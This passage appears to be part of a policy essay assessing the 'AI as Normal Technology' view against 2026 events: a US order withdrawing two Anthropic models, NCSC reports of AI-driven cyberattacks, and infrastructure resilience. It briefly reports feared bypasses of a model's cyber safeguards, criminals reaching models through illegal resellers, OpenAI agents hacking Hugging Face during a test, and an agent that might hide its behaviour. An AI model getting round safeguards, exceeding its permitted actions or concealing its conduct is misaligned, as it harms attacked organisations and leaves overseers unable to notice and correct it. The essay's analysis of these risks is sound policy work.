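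Their alternative is resilience, and their best evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, yet they were free for anyone to use and became standard for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, since for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

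For biological weapons, "AI as Normal Technology" would concentrate defences on the later steps of an attack. Even with good instructions, a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures would also work against terrorists who didn't use AI. They are a less complete answer to Thompson's point about emergent abilities, because a company can only screen for dangers that somebody has already recognised.

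Kapoor and Narayanan say governments haven't done more of this because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government has become bad at all of these. The president's officials, however, can issue an order to an AI company on their own. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. This is realistic, but it is awkward for a view that relies on institutions to adapt.

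### The withdrawal of two AI models

A few weeks later, the American government took a measure of the kind they had warned about. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The company could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

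The order was a precaution, issued because officials feared that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, known weaknesses, which rival models could also find. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. A milder remedy was probably available, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

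The order mostly burdened people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, and one customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic, however, was partly responsible if its safeguards were defective, as a car manufacturer is for faulty brakes.

The government also bypassed ordinary lawmaking, although it did not act entirely outside the law. Congress had passed the export control statute the department relied on, and the customer could challenge the order in court. But Mayer Brown calls this use of the statute novel. The department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The president's executive order on AI, signed ten days earlier, had ruled out its own use to impose "mandatory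 governmental licensing", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the department's order unprecedented and warns that without broader safety rules, officials might have only private, one-off directives to use.

The withdrawal thus had all three marks to a high degree. Reuters reported in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to it. Later events also fit Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that such demands tend to grow. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, DW reported. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the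 most advanced models but didn't publish it. The think tank Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework was voluntary in name only.

The case weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about feasibility. Officials got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn on the day they sent the letter. They could do so because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, so the case provides little evidence about open models. But it shows that a government can restrict access to the leading models for a while. On 26 June, officials allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, including American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in May that early testing could help if it gave defenders more time to prepare. A short restriction can therefore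 support resilience if defenders use the delay to prepare.

A badly made order also doesn't discredit every power to stop a release. Anthropic opposed this order but supports a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts. Such a law would still be precautionary, but Congress would have debated it and companies would know what to expect. That would make it considerably less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test.

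### Attackers do not wait

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply to Thompson that slow diffusion does not protect anyone against misuse. It may even make matters worse. A hospital has to find money for better defences, test them and train its staff, but a criminal can try a new tool immediately. If technology spreads the way Kapoor and Narayanan describe, attackers will often be ahead. They complain in their guide that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, and slow institutions like that are among those that most need defending.

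Events in Britain in autumn 2026 support this. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was also helping defenders. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

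Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, dates the rise from September. Attackers combined software that security teams had designed for testing their own defences with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

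Much of this supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The illegal resellers show how criminals can get around limits on access, and organisations that had repaired old weaknesses were much safer. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also blamed years of "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. But attackers also used open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage for the sake of competition and defence. And although the defensive software had been available to everyone, attackers benefited more from it where organisations had neglected their defences.

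AI can do more than speed up familiar attacks. In early December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the most advanced models. This is consistent with its November findings, which concerned tools that ordinary criminals already had. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, ordinary criminals may soon have abilities that only the leading companies' models have now, and restricting those models would give defenders months of extra time at most.

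Kapoor and Narayanan had already changed their position by then. In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was an urgent risk. They thought it plausible that AI agents would tip the balance towards attackers, and wanted the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing AI. The second admission is significant because a year earlier a core part of their thesis was that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed.

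They maintain that the rest of the framework has held up. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, and that the public reacted strongly. They would expect this if danger grows gradually enough for people to notice and respond. This is fair evidence for their view, though people might not have had the same warning if an agent had been better at hiding its behaviour.

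Essential services may have less time to prepare than Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests. In 2025 they predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is already becoming essential to running American power grids, transport and communications, and that safeguards are not keeping up with adoption. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a change that has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. They recommend building in resilience now, because adding it will be much more expensive once the systems depend on AI.

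Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But a foundation can't force a hospital or a water company to repair its systems. When Britain's Public Health Act of 1848 left most towns free to decide whether to build sewers, many put it off until Parliament required them to.
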